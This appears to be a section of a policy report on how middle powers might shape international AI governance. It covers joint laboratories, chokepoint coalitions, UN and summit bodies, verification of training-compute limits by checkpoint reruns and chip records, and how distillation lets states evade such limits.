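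### CERN or Airbus

Proposals for a shared laboratory often take either CERN or Airbus as their model, and the two would lead to very different laboratories.

Twelve European states founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Members pay according to their national income. The founding convention requires CERN to make its results generally available and bars it from military work. An AI laboratory with the same terms would have to publish its best models, so the United States and China would receive them at the same time as the countries that had paid for them. It also could not easily work on cyber defence, which is the best reason for a middle power to want a frontier model. The EU's new joint laboratory, EFAI, can more easily promise open science because it plans earlier-stage research.

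A joint laboratory that kept its models secret would have to decide who holds the weights. If every member had a copy, each could keep using the model after a quarrel, but a thief could steal the weights from whichever member had the weakest security. If a single member held them, the others would depend on that member much as they now depend on the United States.

Airbus avoided some of these problems because it was a company with its own capital, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from launch customers. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project run by a standards association with little money and no product that any one party had to deliver. Gaia-X never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. But an airliner sells for decades and an AI model for perhaps a year, so an AI company modelled on Airbus would need governments to promise to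 buy future models they had not seen, from a company that might have fallen behind.

### Pressing jointly for limits

Middle powers could instead work together to stop the most dangerous development, above all systems that improve themselves without people in charge. In the strongest version, participating countries would renounce such development themselves. They would then make access to their chip-making machines, memory chips and markets conditional on American and Chinese restraint.

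The suppliers at the main chokepoints would all have to join the coalition. The Netherlands would be essential, but its foreign minister opposes an American bill that would tighten limits on sales of chip-making machines to China. South Korea would have to give up memory chip sales during a boom. The first supplier to leave would win the orders that the others had refused, so the gain from defecting would be very large. The members would also have no way to check the restraint they were demanding.

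Roytburg reported that Amodei proposed a gentler sequence to the UN Security Council on 23 September. States would start with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. The plan could stall at verification, as efforts to control biological weapons did. States agreed to ban those weapons in 1972 but have never agreed on a system of inspection, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after ratifying the treaty.

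Poorer countries worry instead about access to the technology. Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A coalition of rich countries that asked for limits without offering access to AI would probably lose the support of much of Asia and Africa.

### New Delhi and the United Nations

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations supported its closing declaration. The United States had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris. The New Delhi declaration got wider support partly because it is less demanding. It describes voluntary initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, and sets no limits on models. It creates no obligations, so there is no compliance to verify.

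Leading AI companies also made voluntary commitments at the summit to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. Indian developers, including Sarvam, took part alongside the American companies.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence each year but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military uses or can inspect laboratories or give orders to governments. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

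The panel could still be useful to countries without AI laboratories, whose ministers otherwise have to rely on what American companies disclose. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, told the Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Demonstrating that would require tests that most governments cannot run themselves.

China has also set up its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. It appeals to developing countries by promising to share AI. Kazakhstan has joined both it and Pax Silica. Countries risk little by joining a forum that has no prohibitions, unless Washington follows through on its draft letter.

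### Checking a limit on training runs

An agreement with real obligations would need a limit that inspectors could check. For example, governments could ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. On the assumptions used for Sarvam, a run of that size takes about 128,000 Blackwells for 90 days. At 2 kilowatts per chip, they would draw 256 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a violator could spread the run over a year, using about 32,000 chips and drawing only 63 megawatts, about half as much as a medium EU gigafactory. Satellites and electricity records would then help less than sales records from Nvidia and its suppliers, though sales records miss smuggled chips.

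Inspectors would next have to confirm what the declared chips did, by rerunning stretches of training between a developer's saved checkpoints. Suppose that there are 10,000 evenly spaced checkpoints and that inspectors pick 60 of the intervals at random. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, the chance of catching it would be

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

Repeating 60 intervals would take 0.6 per cent of the original computing, or about a week on a cluster the size of Sarvam's. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the results would not match exactly. Inspectors would have to allow some mismatch, which a cheat might exploit. They would also need the weights and the training data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. A neutral country could host the machines used for the reruns.

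Inspectors would not need to monitor every country that trains a model. The table shows how long the largest existing or proposed national clusters would take to reach the limit if they were used for nothing else and ran at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Cluster | Chips | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 GH200s | 14.5 years |
| Sarvam's planned cluster, India | 10,000 Blackwells | 3.2 years |
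| Noetra's planned cluster, Japan | 27,500 Rubins | under 14 months |
| One large EU gigafactory at full size | 100,000 H100 equivalents | 9.5 months |
| Leicht's hypothetical coalition | 3 million Blackwells | 4 days |

Britain and India could stay outside the agreement for now without weakening it much, as long as someone occasionally counted their chips. Japan and the EU would have to join by about the end of the decade.

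An agreement among ten frontier countries would be much harder to manage than one between two. If every government insisted on sending its own inspectors to all the others, two countries would need two inspection teams and ten would need 90. A common inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would need only ten, but all the members would have to trust it. False accusations would also become more likely with more members. If each country had a 5 per cent chance a year of being wrongly accused, there would be at least one false accusation in about 10 per cent of years with two countries and 40 per cent with ten. Any false accusation could give an excuse to a government that wanted to leave the agreement.

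The number of chip suppliers may matter more than the number of model builders. As long as nearly everyone buys from Nvidia, the same records can cover ten buyers about as well as two. These records already cover China less well because it is building its own chips, though Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind".

### How distillation weakens the limit

A ceiling on training compute works only if a model's abilities depend on its compute, and that link weakens over time. If in July 2025 governments had banned training runs as large as Grok 4's to stop models of its ability from spreading, the ban would not have stopped Kimi K2.5. It reached that ability within six months with about a ninetieth of Grok 4's compute, perhaps partly through distillation.

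Distillation also gives countries a way to hide violations. A country could secretly train one large model and use its answers to train small models, each far below the limit. Inspectors could rerun every step of a small model's training and find nothing wrong. If they asked why it was so good, the developer could credit its own research or a legal teacher model. Cheating would be harder to prove with ten countries at the frontier than with two, because the small model would have more possible teachers.

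Governments could try to close this gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's, but a developer that trains on web text cannot say which models it has learned from. Inspectors would therefore have to test what finished models can do as well as count the compute that went into them.

Counting is also harder now that the leading companies use more computing for post-training than for pre-training. From outside, a model attempting practice tasks in post-training looks much like one answering customers, and a developer can spread the work across many sites.

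But distillation would also make an agreement between the United States and China more effective. Followers slow down when they have less to copy, so a deal between the two leaders could hold back most national programmes even if their governments did not sign it. Developers could still distil open-weight models published before the deal.

### Do national models win a seat?

National models have so far not given middle powers a place in the US-China dialogue. South Korea has eight notable models from 2025, by its science ministry's count, and France has Mistral, but neither country takes part. The Netherlands has no comparable developer, yet it got a joint statement with China that covers both military AI and export controls, most likely because of ASML. The best example of a national model gaining its country a place in international talks is Sarvam's participation alongside the American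 companies in New Delhi, but the participants there promised little.

A government with a model close to the frontier might gain special status in an AI treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 reserved the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a device before 1967. France and China qualified, although neither joined until 1992. A government that expects a similar cutoff in an AI treaty has a reason to reach the frontier before the cutoff. If several governments reasoned this way, talks about a limit meant to slow the race would speed it up.

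A government with its own AI developer may also argue for weaker rules, as France, Germany and Italy did over the EU's AI Act in 2023. Exempting models well behind the frontier would be reasonable, but each government would want the threshold set just above its own developer's models, and governments with the most ambitious programmes would push for the highest threshold.

National models at their present size therefore do little to win their owners a seat or to make an agreement harder to reach. A true frontier model would probably win its owner a seat, but mainly because the other members would need that owner's consent, which would also make an agreement harder to reach. The race model also suggests that a strong new rival would make agreement harder, since it can lead the others to cut their precautions.

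A middle power that wants influence without adding to the problem can offer things that Washington and Beijing lack, such as testers whom both accept, a place to rerun training, or chip records. It could also open its own clusters to inspection before any treaty requires it. India or Britain would give up little by doing this, because neither could reach the treaty's limit for years, and inspectors could practise there.
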